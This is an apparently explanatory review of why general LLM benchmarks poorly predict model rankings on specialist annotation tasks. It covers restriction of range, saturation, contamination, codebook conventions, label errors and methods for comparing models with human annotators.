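The general benchmark may also measure the wrong thing. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Sainz, Perez and colleagues trained and compared models for Basque, which has about a thousandth as much text on the web as English. About 1,680 Basque speakers typed requests and chose between two models' answers, producing 12,890 judgements. Sainz and colleagues then checked which benchmarks ranked the models as the speakers did.

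The average of the Basque benchmarks predicted the models' ranking on the task well, with a rank correlation above 0.80. The average of the English benchmarks had a positive but non-significant correlation, and the Spanish average had none. The most predictive Basque benchmarks included several originally written in Basque rather than translated from English.

This study measured preferences rather than labelling, and its design exaggerates the contrast. Most of the models were variants of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained further on different mixtures of Basque and English material. They differed greatly in Basque but started with the same ability in English, so English scores were unlikely to separate them. Many specialist tasks are similar, though, because the candidate models do about equally well on general exams and differ in the one ability the user needs.

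The benchmarks ranked the study's models well overall, but they put the two strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, in the opposite order from the speakers' ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on every Basque benchmark, averaging 85.5% against GPT-4o's 81.5%, but the speakers preferred GPT-4o by a margin larger than the statistical uncertainty.

### Restriction of range

Universities and employers have long had this problem. Entrance test scores can predict students' grades quite well across all applicants but poorly among those admitted, even though the test is the same. This is because admitted students all have high scores, and the small differences in their scores are easily outweighed by everything else that affects grades. Psychologists call this *restriction of range*.

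Let *r* be the correlation between general scores and task scores across all models, with both measured in standard deviations from the mean. A model's task score is then *r* times its general score, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with its general score and has a variance of 1 − *r*².

Now consider a shortlist. Let *u* be the spread of general scores on the shortlist divided by their spread across all models. The part of the task score that comes from general ability has a variance of *r*²*u*² on the shortlist, while the remainder varies as much as before. The correlation within the shortlist is therefore

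r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose the correlation across all models is 0.8 and the shortlisted models have a quarter of the full spread in general ability. Then r′ = 0.2 / √(0.36 + 0.04), or about 0.32. General ability explains 64% of the variation in task scores across all models, but only 10% on the shortlist.

| Correlation across all models | Shortlist has half the spread | Shortlist has a quarter of the spread | Shortlist has a tenth of the spread |
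|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.8 means the higher-ranked of two models has about an 80% chance of also being better at the task. At a correlation of 0.32, the chance is about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

The spread in general ability among the top models can realistically be a quarter of the spread among all models. In Ibrahim and Zaki's results, the median macro-F1 can serve as a rough measure of a model's general ability at labelling. Its standard deviation is 4.9 points across all 19 language models and 1.2 points across the top eight, a ratio of 0.24.

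If price stands in for a model's general standing, their prices allow a crude check on the whole argument. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between cost per item and median macro-F1 is 0.79. The seven most expensive models also have the seven highest medians, so price would have picked the right shortlist. Among those seven, the correlation is −0.18. Seven models are too few to distinguish −0.18 from zero, or even from the 0.32 in the example, but these models are clearly too close for price to help choose between them.

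Price is an imperfect stand-in because it also reflects profit margins and how much text a model writes before it answers. Published benchmark scores are imperfect too, because each score applies to a model at a particular setting. The leaderboard that Zhu analysed had 548 entries, many of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Ibrahim and Zaki ran the OpenAI and Google models at a low setting, so comparing those results with exam scores obtained at a high setting is, in effect, comparing different systems.

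The formula also implies that models with nearly identical leaderboard scores can differ a lot on a given task. In the example, the shortlist has a quarter of the full spread in general scores but 63% (√0.40) of the full spread in task scores. On the task of labelling emotions, the eight models in the table above scored between 47.6 and 61.9, although their medians over all 15 tasks lie within four points of each other. A poor choice from a good shortlist could therefore have lowered the score by about 14 points, with no sign of this in the general ranking.

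The calculation assumes that general and task scores are related in the same way among the top models as among the rest. Epoch AI similarly notes that its own correlations depend heavily on the range of models tested. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Another covers only models released since December 2024, a short enough period for rankings to differ between benchmarks.

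### Saturated benchmarks

General scores are often less informative for the highest-scoring models than the formula assumes. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models' scores are so close together, and so near the highest score yet reached, that it can no longer distinguish the models.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 widely used benchmarks. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the gap that chance alone might produce. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means that the gap is much smaller than chance might produce. On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated (0.7 or more), including 14 that were very highly saturated (0.9 or more).

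The figure of "nearly half" depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate noise. They use the square root of the number of questions as the effective size of a test, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. This makes the noise look much larger. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the saturation index is 0.94, or very highly saturated. Using all 1,000 questions as the effective size would give 0.13, which is low. When they used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, but the order from most to least saturated hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The results support the claim that some benchmarks are much more saturated than others, but not that half are useless for comparing the top models.

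*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) found that 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Consistent with the other evidence here, the survey concludes that a saturated benchmark can still work as a coarse filter but becomes unreliable for ranking the best models.

Saturation adds to the restriction of range. Shortlisted models already differ little in general ability, and on a saturated benchmark much of the remaining difference in their scores is chance. A newer, harder benchmark spreads the models out again, which helps if the extra difficulty is related to the user's task. But a benchmark could become harder by asking for longer mathematical proofs, which may have nothing to do with deciding whether a contract clause grants an audit right.

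### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is *contaminated* if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, which can also raise the top scores without any gain in ability.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) reviewed published results on reasoning benchmarks and found that at least one family of models had reached 80% accuracy on nearly all of those released before 2025. Scores often dropped when a harder benchmark replaced an old one. The scores alone don't show whether the drop came from the harder questions or from contamination that had inflated the earlier scores.

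Contamination affects the ranking prediction only if it helps some models more than others. If every developer trained on the same leaked questions, all the scores would be too high but the order would be about right. Zhu cites a related study that used benchmark scores to build a price index for AI models. Leaving out the benchmarks suspected of contamination changed the index considerably but barely changed the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.998). This suggests that contamination is a bigger problem for the level and progress predictions than for the ranking prediction.

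However, this correlation covers a whole list of models, so it barely changes when two neighbours near the top swap places, and those swaps matter most to someone with a shortlist. The correlation can reassure a buyer choosing between a strong model and a weak one, but it offers much less reassurance when the choice is between Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Labelling tasks can be contaminated too. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that all their tasks are public and older than the models they tested, so some models may have seen the gold labels during training. If so, the ranking on those tasks would partly reflect what was in each model's training data, and it would not carry over to texts that are new to all of them. Tichý and colleagues keep their test items and the models' answers off the web, partly for this reason. Even a public ranking on a very similar labelling task may therefore not match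 the ranking on a firm's own unpublished documents.

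## Why can a model that passes expert exams mislabel expert data?

Exam questions mainly test knowledge, but much of the difficulty in annotation is in the instructions. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, point out that MMLU questions are concise and don't require a model to work through complex instructions or long passages. Even IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, uses simple constraints such as answering only in lower case. By contrast, one of the codebooks they studied has 3,910 words and 142 labels, and annotators apply it to sentences that are typically 16 words long.

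A model can therefore know a subject well and still choose the wrong label, for reasons that lie in the task.

### The ordinary meaning of a label

Researchers who study protests don't agree on what counts as one. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or an issue. CAMEO, a common scheme for coding political events, excludes them. BFRS, a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, leaves out non-violent protests. If a user asks a model whether a news story describes a "protest" without defining the term, the model uses the word's ordinary meaning.

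Giving the model the full codebook should fix this, but only if the model follows it. Halterman and Keith tested whether open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters follow codebooks, mostly using the BFRS codebook, which has 12 labels. A crowd fighting the police is a riot in ordinary English, but BFRS normally labels it a "violent political demonstration" because neither side in a BFRS riot can be a state force.

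One test added a note to the codebook saying that a category "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant", and added a remark about elephants to the news story. It covered all four combinations of changed and unchanged codebook and story. The model should reject the usual label only when both have changed, so a model that goes by the label's ordinary meaning and ignores the note can get the other three combinations right but will fail that one. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, the only two models taken this far, did poorly.

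In two more tests, Halterman and Keith changed the label names. They replaced the names with meaningless ones such as "LABEL_1", and then shuffled the real names among the definitions, so that "riot" might appear above the definition of something else. Both models did worse, whereas a model that relied on the definitions would have scored about the same each time. In a separate comparison, Mistral-7B's score went up when they deleted the definitions and left only the label names.

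Some of the errors they read by hand fit the same explanation. Mistral-7B labelled a manifesto sentence in favour of education funding as pro-welfare, even though the codebook entry for that label reads, "This category excludes education." It also labelled one event a rally, apparently because the first sentence contained the word "rally", although the event clearly met the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

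These were small models from 2024, and shuffled label names would confuse people too. Stronger models probably follow written rules better. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, coded outpatient notes much more accurately once the prompt described how the local coders worked. A model like that is more likely to mislabel data because the prompt leaves out a rule than because it fails to follow one.

Emotion labelling suggests how much a dataset's particular use of its labels can matter. Claude Opus 5, the best of the 19 language models that Ibrahim and Zaki tested on this task, had a macro-F1 of 61.9. An open decision model with only 2 billion parameters, decider-2b, scored 81.0. Greater general ability can't explain that lead. The obvious explanation is that decider-2b had learned how this dataset uses its labels, and because the dataset is public, the model may have been trained on it.

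### The empathy task

The most extreme failure in Ibrahim and Zaki's study was on conversations in which people support one another with mental health problems. The labels record whether each reply shows strong, weak or no "exploration", the part of empathy that consists of asking about the other person's feelings and experiences. The test has 498 replies, 166 for each label.

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (Ziems et al., 2023), RoBERTa scored 71.6 macro-F1 after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the evaluation, and the 19 language models of 2026 scored between 20.6 and 31.4, below the 33.3 expected from random guessing.

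The below-chance scores come from the way macro-F1 penalises a model that nearly always gives the same answer. A model that answered "none" to every reply would label a third of them correctly but score only 16.7. The real models came close to doing this. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best macro-F1, still labelled 39.2% of the replies correctly, slightly more than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

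Ibrahim and Zaki published a full breakdown for the decision model Jev:

| Annotators' label | Jev answered "strong" | Jev answered "weak" | Jev answered "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 26 | 136 |
| Weak | 5 | 28 | 133 |
| None | 0 | 13 | 153 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had nearly the same pattern. It found 4% of the strong explorations and 15% of the weak ones.

There are three plausible explanations: the models lack the ability, the prompt doesn't convey the annotators' convention, or something is wrong with the test.

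Lack of ability is the least convincing explanation. A small model from 2019 learned the task, so it can't require great sophistication. General progress hasn't improved results on it either. ChatGPT labelled 187 of these 498 replies correctly in 2023, and Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 183 correctly in 2026, although accuracy rose from 49% to 66% over the 14 tasks where Ibrahim and Zaki could compare the two item by item. The stronger models of 2026 also do no better than the weaker ones. Llama 4 Scout, which had one of the lowest medians across all the tasks, scored 30.6 on empathy, compared with 29.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. The task may still need a skill that models acquire only from many labelled examples.

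Several faults in the test can be ruled out. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave no unreadable answers on this task, and forcing it to answer in a fixed format raised its macro-F1 only from 27.1 to 29.2. A mix-up in the answer key wouldn't explain the result either, because Ibrahim and Zaki checked by hand which answer option stood for which label, and no other way of matching Jev's three answers to the three labels would give it more than its current 185 correct answers. The gold labels aren't random, because RoBERTa was able to learn them.

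The models' confidence suggests that they mislabelled the replies because they did not know the annotators' convention. Claude Opus 5 is usually well calibrated, with an average gap of about 7 percentage points between its stated confidence and its accuracy on a typical task, but on empathy the gap was 51 points. Jev was at least 90% confident in its labels for 78% of the replies, but only 38% of those labels were correct. A well-calibrated model that had trouble judging the replies would have reported low confidence. High confidence with low accuracy is what one would expect from a model that applies a clear rule different from the annotators'.

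Jev's few positive answers also fit this explanation. It labelled 76 replies as showing some exploration, strong or weak, and the annotators agreed on 63 of them (83%). They would have agreed on 67% of replies picked at random. So Jev detected part of what the annotators meant by exploration, but its threshold was far higher than theirs, and it missed 269 of the 332 replies that they thought showed exploration.

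However, the models would also answer "none" with confidence if the prompt showed them less of the conversation than the annotators and RoBERTa had seen, or the wrong part of it. Ibrahim and Zaki kept the 2023 prompt word for word, apart from an added line asking for a confidence score, so their results can't distinguish this problem from a missing convention. To tell the two apart, someone who knows the labelling scheme could label the replies from exactly what the models see, and the models could try again with the annotators' definitions and a few labelled replies. If the person did well and the models improved, the convention was missing. If the person also answered "none" most of the time, the fault is in what the models were shown.

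### Large label sets

An annotator may need to judge the boundary between any two labels. With 12 labels there are 66 pairs, and with 142 there are 10,011, so a codebook can't have a rule for each pair. Halterman and Keith used a 142-label codebook for classifying sentences from party manifestos by policy, and its label definitions have a median length of 14 words.

The two small models scored at most 0.21 in weighted F1 on the manifestos, compared with 0.57 on the Pakistani data and 0.65 on the American protest data, which has eight labels. Part of the problem was invalid answers. In a sample of 62 answers from Mistral-7B, 45% broke the instructions, for example by giving several labels or inventing one. Fine-tuning on about 8,000 labelled sentences raised its score from 0.15 to 0.38, which was still very low.

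Current models have this problem too. One of Ibrahim and Zaki's tasks is to match a film character to one of 114 tropes. Opus 5 scored best, with a macro-F1 of 26.2, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave invalid answers for 93 of the 114 characters. Restricting Gemini 3.8 Flash to the permitted answers raised its accuracy from 31.0% to 41.6%, but the same change made little difference on most other tasks. The trope scores are very noisy because the test has only about one character per trope.

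GPT-4's much higher score of 44.9 on this task in 2023 is probably not comparable, because the 2023 evaluation probably scored the task differently. Its figure for random guessing was 36.9, whereas a guess among 114 options should be right a few per cent of the time at most.

The number of labels alone doesn't determine how hard a task is. The best models tagged eighteenth-century letters with about 97% accuracy using 139 part-of-speech tags, yet models from 2024 and early 2025 scored below 50% on court decisions with seven labels. Parts of speech follow a grammatical tradition that linguists have written about at length, so a model can learn most of the boundaries from ordinary training text. Policy categories and character tropes overlap much more, and each project defines the boundaries between them in its own way.

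A prompt can't usefully explain 72,000 diagnosis codes, so the annotator has to find the right code before judging whether it applies. That search is probably much of the difficulty, since models did far better when software narrowed the list first.

### Rare labels

A rare label is harder to assign reliably than a common one, even if the model is equally good at recognising both. Suppose a model finds 90% of the texts to which a label applies and wrongly adds it to 2% of the others. In a collection of 10,000 texts, the results depend on how common the label is:

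| | Label applies to 30% of texts | Label applies to 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with the label | 3,000 | 100 |
| Found by the model | 2,700 | 90 |
| Wrongly labelled | 140 | 198 |
| Precision | 95% | 31% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy | 95.6% | 97.9% |

Because 9,900 texts don't have the label, even a small error rate on them produces enough false alarms to outnumber the 90 correct finds. Accuracy still goes up. Exams don't have this problem, because a candidate's score doesn't depend on how common the correct answer is.

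Fine-tuning helps with this because a model trained on a project's own examples also learns how common each label is, which a zero-shot model usually has to guess. If the zero-shot model readily assigns a rare label to doubtful texts, it will produce far too many false alarms, and if it avoids the label, it will miss most of the real cases.

### Context that the annotators had

Sometimes the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine the label. The annotators of the Pakistani dataset read newspaper stories, but Halterman and Keith couldn't obtain the stories. Their models received only the annotators' summaries, which had a median length of 28 words. If a summary omits the detail that made an event a riot, the model can't recover it.

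In their study, misreading and bad reasoning were more common problems than missing context. They sorted 136 of Mistral-7B's answers by type of error and attributed only four to missing context or a fault in collecting the text. They attributed about half of the Pakistani sample and more than a quarter of the other two to misreading or bad reasoning. They probably missed some cases of missing context, because a reader who sees only the summary can't always tell that it lacks something.

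The label can also depend on events after the text ends. In Ibrahim and Zaki's toxicity task, a model reads the early part of an online conversation and predicts whether it will later turn hostile, so much of the information it needs isn't in the text. The best language model scored 63.0 and fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 64.6, compared with 50 for guessing.

Comparing this task with empathy suggests how to tell the two causes apart. Training on a project's examples can teach a model the project's conventions, but can't supply information missing from the text. On toxicity, the fine-tuned model was less than two points ahead of the best zero-shot model, as expected if the missing information limits both. On empathy, it was 40 points ahead, so the text RoBERTa saw must contain most of the information needed to assign the label. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a fine-tuned model can also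 learn superficial patterns that happen to go with a label in one dataset.

### Unfamiliar formats

Low scores on specialist benchmarks can also mislead. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, argue that such scores often underestimate what models can do, because the models have had little practice with the task format.

Other researchers had already proposed training every model briefly on a task before testing it, so that none has an advantage from earlier practice. This normally requires a set of labelled training examples, which specialist tasks often lack. Wang and Heckel's method needs hardly any. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. There are two stages:

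1. The model practises on a single labelled example and receives a reward when its answer is correct. This teaches it what kind of answer the task requires.
2. The model answers each test question 32 times, without access to the gold labels. The most common answer counts as correct, and the model receives a reward for agreeing with it.

The method was tested on a clinical benchmark in which the model reads a patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports, then identifies which of four conditions the patient has. The first stage used one labelled case of each condition. The method raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma-3-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, from 21.9%, which is below chance, to 42.3%. It raised the accuracy of MedGemma-3-4B, a medical version with 4 billion parameters, from 69.4% to 86%. Two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family became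 about as accurate as the human doctors in an earlier study.

Four labelled cases can't teach a model much medicine, so the models probably already had most of the knowledge behind these gains. The gains may not be entirely a matter of format, though, because reinforcement learning can also make a model's reasoning more consistent. The models also practised, without labels, on the same cases that Wang and Heckel then used to test them. On a mathematics benchmark, testing on separate questions gave nearly the same scores, but Wang and Heckel did not report this check for the clinical cases.

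Training on the question format can also change how models rank. The rank correlation between models' scores on two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.58 to 0.91 after this training. Before it, versions of one mathematics model that other researchers had trained further led the original by 27 points on average. That lead nearly disappeared once every version had received the format training. Some of the differences between models on general benchmarks may therefore reflect how much each had trained on similar questions.

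The second stage depends on the most common answer usually being right. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage with one small model, the model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers and scored 25%, the same as guessing. A misunderstood convention would probably cause the same problem. On the empathy task, the most common answer is "none", so the second stage would reward the models for the error they already make. The method can bring out medical knowledge that an unfamiliar format hides, but it cannot reveal that the annotators use a word differently.

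The experiments used small open models because the training changes a model's weights. Large commercial models have been trained on a much wider range of formats, so unfamiliar formats probably reduce their performance less, but no comparable experiment has measured how much less.

### Predicting which tasks will go wrong

Ibrahim and Zaki tested whether five features of a task could explain where their low-cost decision model, Jev, fell furthest behind the best language model. They correlated each feature with the gap between the two models across their 15 main tasks. The table gives the results for four of the features. A positive correlation means that Jev tended to do better relative to the best model as the feature increased.

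| Feature of the task | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | +0.41 | 0.13 |
| How evenly the labels occur | −0.36 | 0.19 |
| Length of the text | −0.44 | 0.10 |
| Score of fine-tuned RoBERTa | +0.01 | 0.97 |

None of the correlations is statistically significant. Jev's deficit tended to shrink as the number of labels grew, which is the opposite of what we would expect if large label sets were especially hard for weaker models. The fifth feature, whether the task concerns single utterances, conversations or whole documents, made little difference, with median deficits of 8.9, 12.8 and 12.2 points respectively.

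With only 15 tasks, a correlation has to be about 0.5 to reach significance, so the test would miss a true correlation of 0.4 about two times in three. Text length could easily matter without the test detecting it. The test also measured the gap between a cheap model and a strong one, not how badly models do in general. On empathy, Jev was only 4.5 points behind the best model because every model failed, so this measure makes one of the worst tasks in the study look like one of the easier ones.

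The result is still a reason for caution about all the explanations in this section. Each rests on a few tasks, which researchers often examined because something had gone wrong. Several causes usually operate at once. Diagnosis coding, for example, combines an enormous label set with rare labels, local habits and records that the model may not see. Nobody has yet shown that features such as the number of labels or the length of the texts can predict a model's accuracy on a new task.

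## When the model and the expert disagree, which one is wrong?

Gold labels can be wrong because the people who make them make mistakes, although the explanations so far have mostly assumed that the labels are correct and that the fault is in the model, the prompt or the task. The text and the codebook may also allow more than one reading, in which case neither the model nor the annotator is wrong.

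### How wrong gold labels lower a good score

Suppose a task has two labels. A model is right on 95% of the texts, the gold labels are right on 90%, and the two make their errors independently. They match when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855). They also match when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), because with two labels there is only one wrong answer to give. The model therefore appears to be right 86% of the time. In general, if the model's true accuracy is *a* and that of the gold labels is *g*,

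apparent accuracy = ag + (1 − a)(1 − g)

| Model's true accuracy | Gold labels 100% right | 95% right | 90% right | 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 77% | 74% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% |
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 77% |
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |

Even a flawless model can't score higher than the bottom row. Errors in the gold labels also make progress look smaller than it is. With gold labels that are 90% right, a model that improves from 90% to 100% accuracy gains only 8 points in measured score. The models stay in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink, so a sample of a few hundred texts is less likely to separate them.

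Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of how good the gold labels are. Two people who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will agree on 82% of the texts. If they agree on much less than that, each is probably right less than 90% of the time.

A model's mistakes may not be independent of the annotators' mistakes. If 10% of the gold labels are wrong and a model makes exactly the same mistakes, it scores 100%, while a model that labels every text correctly scores 90%. A model trained on the annotators' own labels can learn their systematic mistakes, so wrong gold labels can change the ranking of models as well as their scores.

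Annotation errors distort scores most for rare labels, because annotators, like models, produce many false positives when few texts have the label. If annotators mislabel 2% of 10,000 texts and only 100 truly have the label, the gold labels contain 98 true positives and 198 false positives. Even a model that labels every text correctly would then have an F1 of only about 0.49 on that label.

### Fourteen studies, labelled again

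Nobody knows the true label of most texts, so researchers can't directly check how often the gold labels are wrong. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) avoided this problem in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* by comparing models with people instead of with an answer key. They asked whether a model agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another, and whether models and people find the same texts difficult.

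They used 14 published political-science studies. Thirteen came from three leading journals. They chose the last, on whether United Nations speeches present climate change as a security threat, as a hard case because the concept is rare in ordinary text. From each study they chose one yes-or-no label and drew 100 texts at random. The three authors, all doctoral students, labelled the texts separately without discussing them. Thirteen models, ranging from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both 2026), were given the same codebooks. Each of 165 crowd workers also labelled 20 texts from one study.

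The three students' agreement varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 on whether a campaign message attacks the opponent and −0.02 on whether a parliamentary speech uses emotive rhetoric. On the speeches, any two students gave the same answer 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. Nakamura and colleagues split the studies into two groups of seven by how well the students agreed.

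| | Studies with higher human agreement | Studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between each model and the students, without Mistral 7B | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Models match a student when the other two students agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match a student when the other two students disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models when the students are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
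| Disagreement among models when the students are split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

Every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. In the group with lower agreement, these models all agreed with the students slightly better than the students did with one another. This would happen if the models made fewer random slips than the students.

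The models also disagree with each other more on the texts that split the students. The last two rows measure this disagreement on a scale from 0, when all the models give the same answer, to 0.5, when they divide evenly, and it roughly triples on those texts. With two labels and three students, a student whose colleagues disagree is always in the majority. The 66% and 65% in the row above them therefore mean that models sided with the majority on about two-thirds of the split texts, where guessing would give half.

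In one disputed speech, the Maldives called climate change a present reality "seriously threatening the very survival of our people". The label is for speeches that treat climate change as a matter of security, conflict or instability. The codebook lists existential harm and rising seas as borderline cases but doesn't give a label for them, so an annotator can answer yes or no without breaking any rule.

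A specialist might still know the answer. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on two of the studies with five political scientists who work on those subjects. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that were easy for the models and 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. The sample was only 20 texts per study, but if expertise had settled the contested texts, agreement should have dropped much less.

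The crowd workers agreed with the students much less than the models did. In the two studies that the specialists checked, the crowd workers agreed with one another on only 60% of the easy texts. Much of their disagreement therefore came from carelessness or confusion rather than from the texts.

If the codebook causes disagreement, a better codebook should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote a codebook for labelling memos and discussions in which American officials advised on Cold War crises. The label marks texts about an adversary's politics rather than its military forces. With clearer rules and examples, agreement among the student annotators rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between several recent models and the students reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two of the small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

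Part of the students' gain may have come from familiarity, because they labelled the same 100 texts twice and one of them had written the revised codebook. But familiarity doesn't explain all of it, because crowd workers who had not seen the texts before also did better with the revised codebook.

### How far the result reaches

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that annotation quality alone gives little reason to prefer attentive human coders over models. Their evidence supports this for political texts and for coders who have only the written instructions. Several features of the study's design make it easier for a model to look as good as a person.

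The students did not train on the tasks or reconcile their answers, although both steps are standard practice. Nakamura and colleagues accept that a trained team would probably have agreed more often, which would have set a higher standard for the models to meet.

Most of the original studies had not published their codebooks, so GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models tested, drafted new ones from the articles, and the students checked them. The drafting instructions limited each definition and rule to ten words. Rules that short leave many cases open, so the study design probably created some of the ambiguity.

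To meet this objection, Nakamura and colleagues repeated the exercise with three detailed codebooks that other researchers had written:

- **British party manifestos** (economic policy, social policy or neither). The six original coders agreed with one another at 0.45. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them at about 0.44.
- **Nostalgia in European manifestos.** The four original coders agreed at 0.56. GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 with them, and Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, reached 0.57.
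- **Political violence in Pakistan**, with the 12-label codebook that Halterman and Keith had tested. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels at 0.64 and 0.67, but the three students managed only 0.46.

The main result therefore doesn't depend on the short codebooks, at least for the strongest models. The Pakistani dataset is public, so its labels may have been in the models' training data, but the models clearly followed a long codebook at least as well as careful people did.

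Sampling error is also a problem. In four of the 14 studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, so changing one label out of 100 can change alpha a lot. The students agreed on 90% of the texts when labelling whether American diplomats were discussing commercial issues, yet alpha was only 0.37. A model that looks equal to people on such a small sample could be noticeably better or worse.

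All the texts came from political science, and most of the labels were yes or no. An educated reader can usually understand a manifesto. Nobody has shown the same pattern for diagnosis codes or the treatment of legal precedents, where an untrained reader may not understand the text at all.

Annotators with equal agreement can also make different errors. When three people disagree about doubtful speeches, their errors partly cancel out. A model that always answers yes to those speeches pushes the total up every time, which matters if someone counts the labels or runs a regression on them. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead. Suppose a model answers yes for 300 of 1,000 speeches, and reviewers judge 100 speeches to be ambiguous, including 40 of the 300. Counting every ambiguous speech as a no gives 26%, and counting every one as a yes gives 36%. The true share lies between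 them if the labels on the other 900 speeches are correct.

### The case for trusting expert consensus

Tseng and colleagues, who found that strong models fell well short of experts, took nearly the opposite position. They treated the experts' consensus labels as the truth. They recruited no new annotators because they thought a comparison with people less qualified than the original experts would be unfair.

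If three experts are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 97% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would then appear to be right on 92.5% of the texts, compared with 86% if it were checked against a single expert. Discussion can do even better than voting, because one expert may point out a sentence that the others missed. If the label is a convention, the team that owns the codebook has the authority to settle it.

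Discussion also produces shared understandings that nobody writes down. Nakamura and colleagues kept their students from talking because a model can't follow a rule that exists only in the annotators' memories. Their study therefore tested whether a model can apply written instructions as consistently as a person, whereas Tseng and colleagues tested whether it reproduces what a team of experts decided, which is what a law firm needs if new labels have to match its existing archive.

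"Expert" can also cover a wide range of people. The contract dataset that Tseng and colleagues used took a year's work by dozens of law students, lawyers and machine-learning researchers.

Suppose a tenth of the gold labels in each dataset were wrong, with the errors spread evenly across the other labels. The best score on contract clauses, 87%, would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 97%, and the best score on court decisions, 47%, to about 51%. Gold-label errors could therefore explain most of the gap on contracts, but not the failure on court decisions.

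### The alternative annotator test

A user without a trusted answer key can still check whether a model is as good as another annotator would be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that needs at least three annotators, who label the same 50 to 100 texts. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator, say Anna. For each text, work out what share of the other annotators chose the same label as the model, and what share chose the same label as Anna.
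2. Find the percentage of texts on which the model did at least as well as Anna, and the percentage on which Anna did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from Anna's percentage, because a model is cheaper than a person. Then use a paired t-test to check whether the model's percentage is significantly higher than what remains.
4. Do the same for every other annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
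5. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that, on 100 contract clauses, the model and Anna do equally well on 70, the model does better on 12 and Anna does better on 18. The model then does at least as well as Anna on 82% of the clauses, and Anna does at least as well as the model on 88%. With an allowance of 20 points, the model has to beat 68%, and its score is significantly higher (p ≈ 0.006). With an allowance of 10 points, it has to beat 78%, and its score is not significantly higher (p ≈ 0.23).

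The choice of allowance therefore decides many results. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. In their tests, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. They recommend a larger allowance for experts because replacing an expert saves more money. But this gives models the most lenient test in fields such as law and medicine, where mistakes usually have the worst consequences. Calderon and colleagues say that users may choose another value if they can justify it, and they list the consequences of errors as one possible reason.

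They tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompt. Raw accuracy by itself was a poor guide to whether a model passed. On a task with 16 possible relations between two words, GPT-4o matched the majority label 38% of the time and still passed, because the crowd workers agreed with one another on only a third of the pairs. On a task where experts compared two chatbot conversations, it matched the majority 68% of the time but beat none of the three experts.

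A model can also pass the test by accident. People rating the factual consistency of summaries gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B gave it about as often and passed, although its ratings across the whole dataset had almost no correlation with the human ratings. For labels this unbalanced, Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. Another version, for users with only one expert, checks whether the model matches the expert better than non-experts do.

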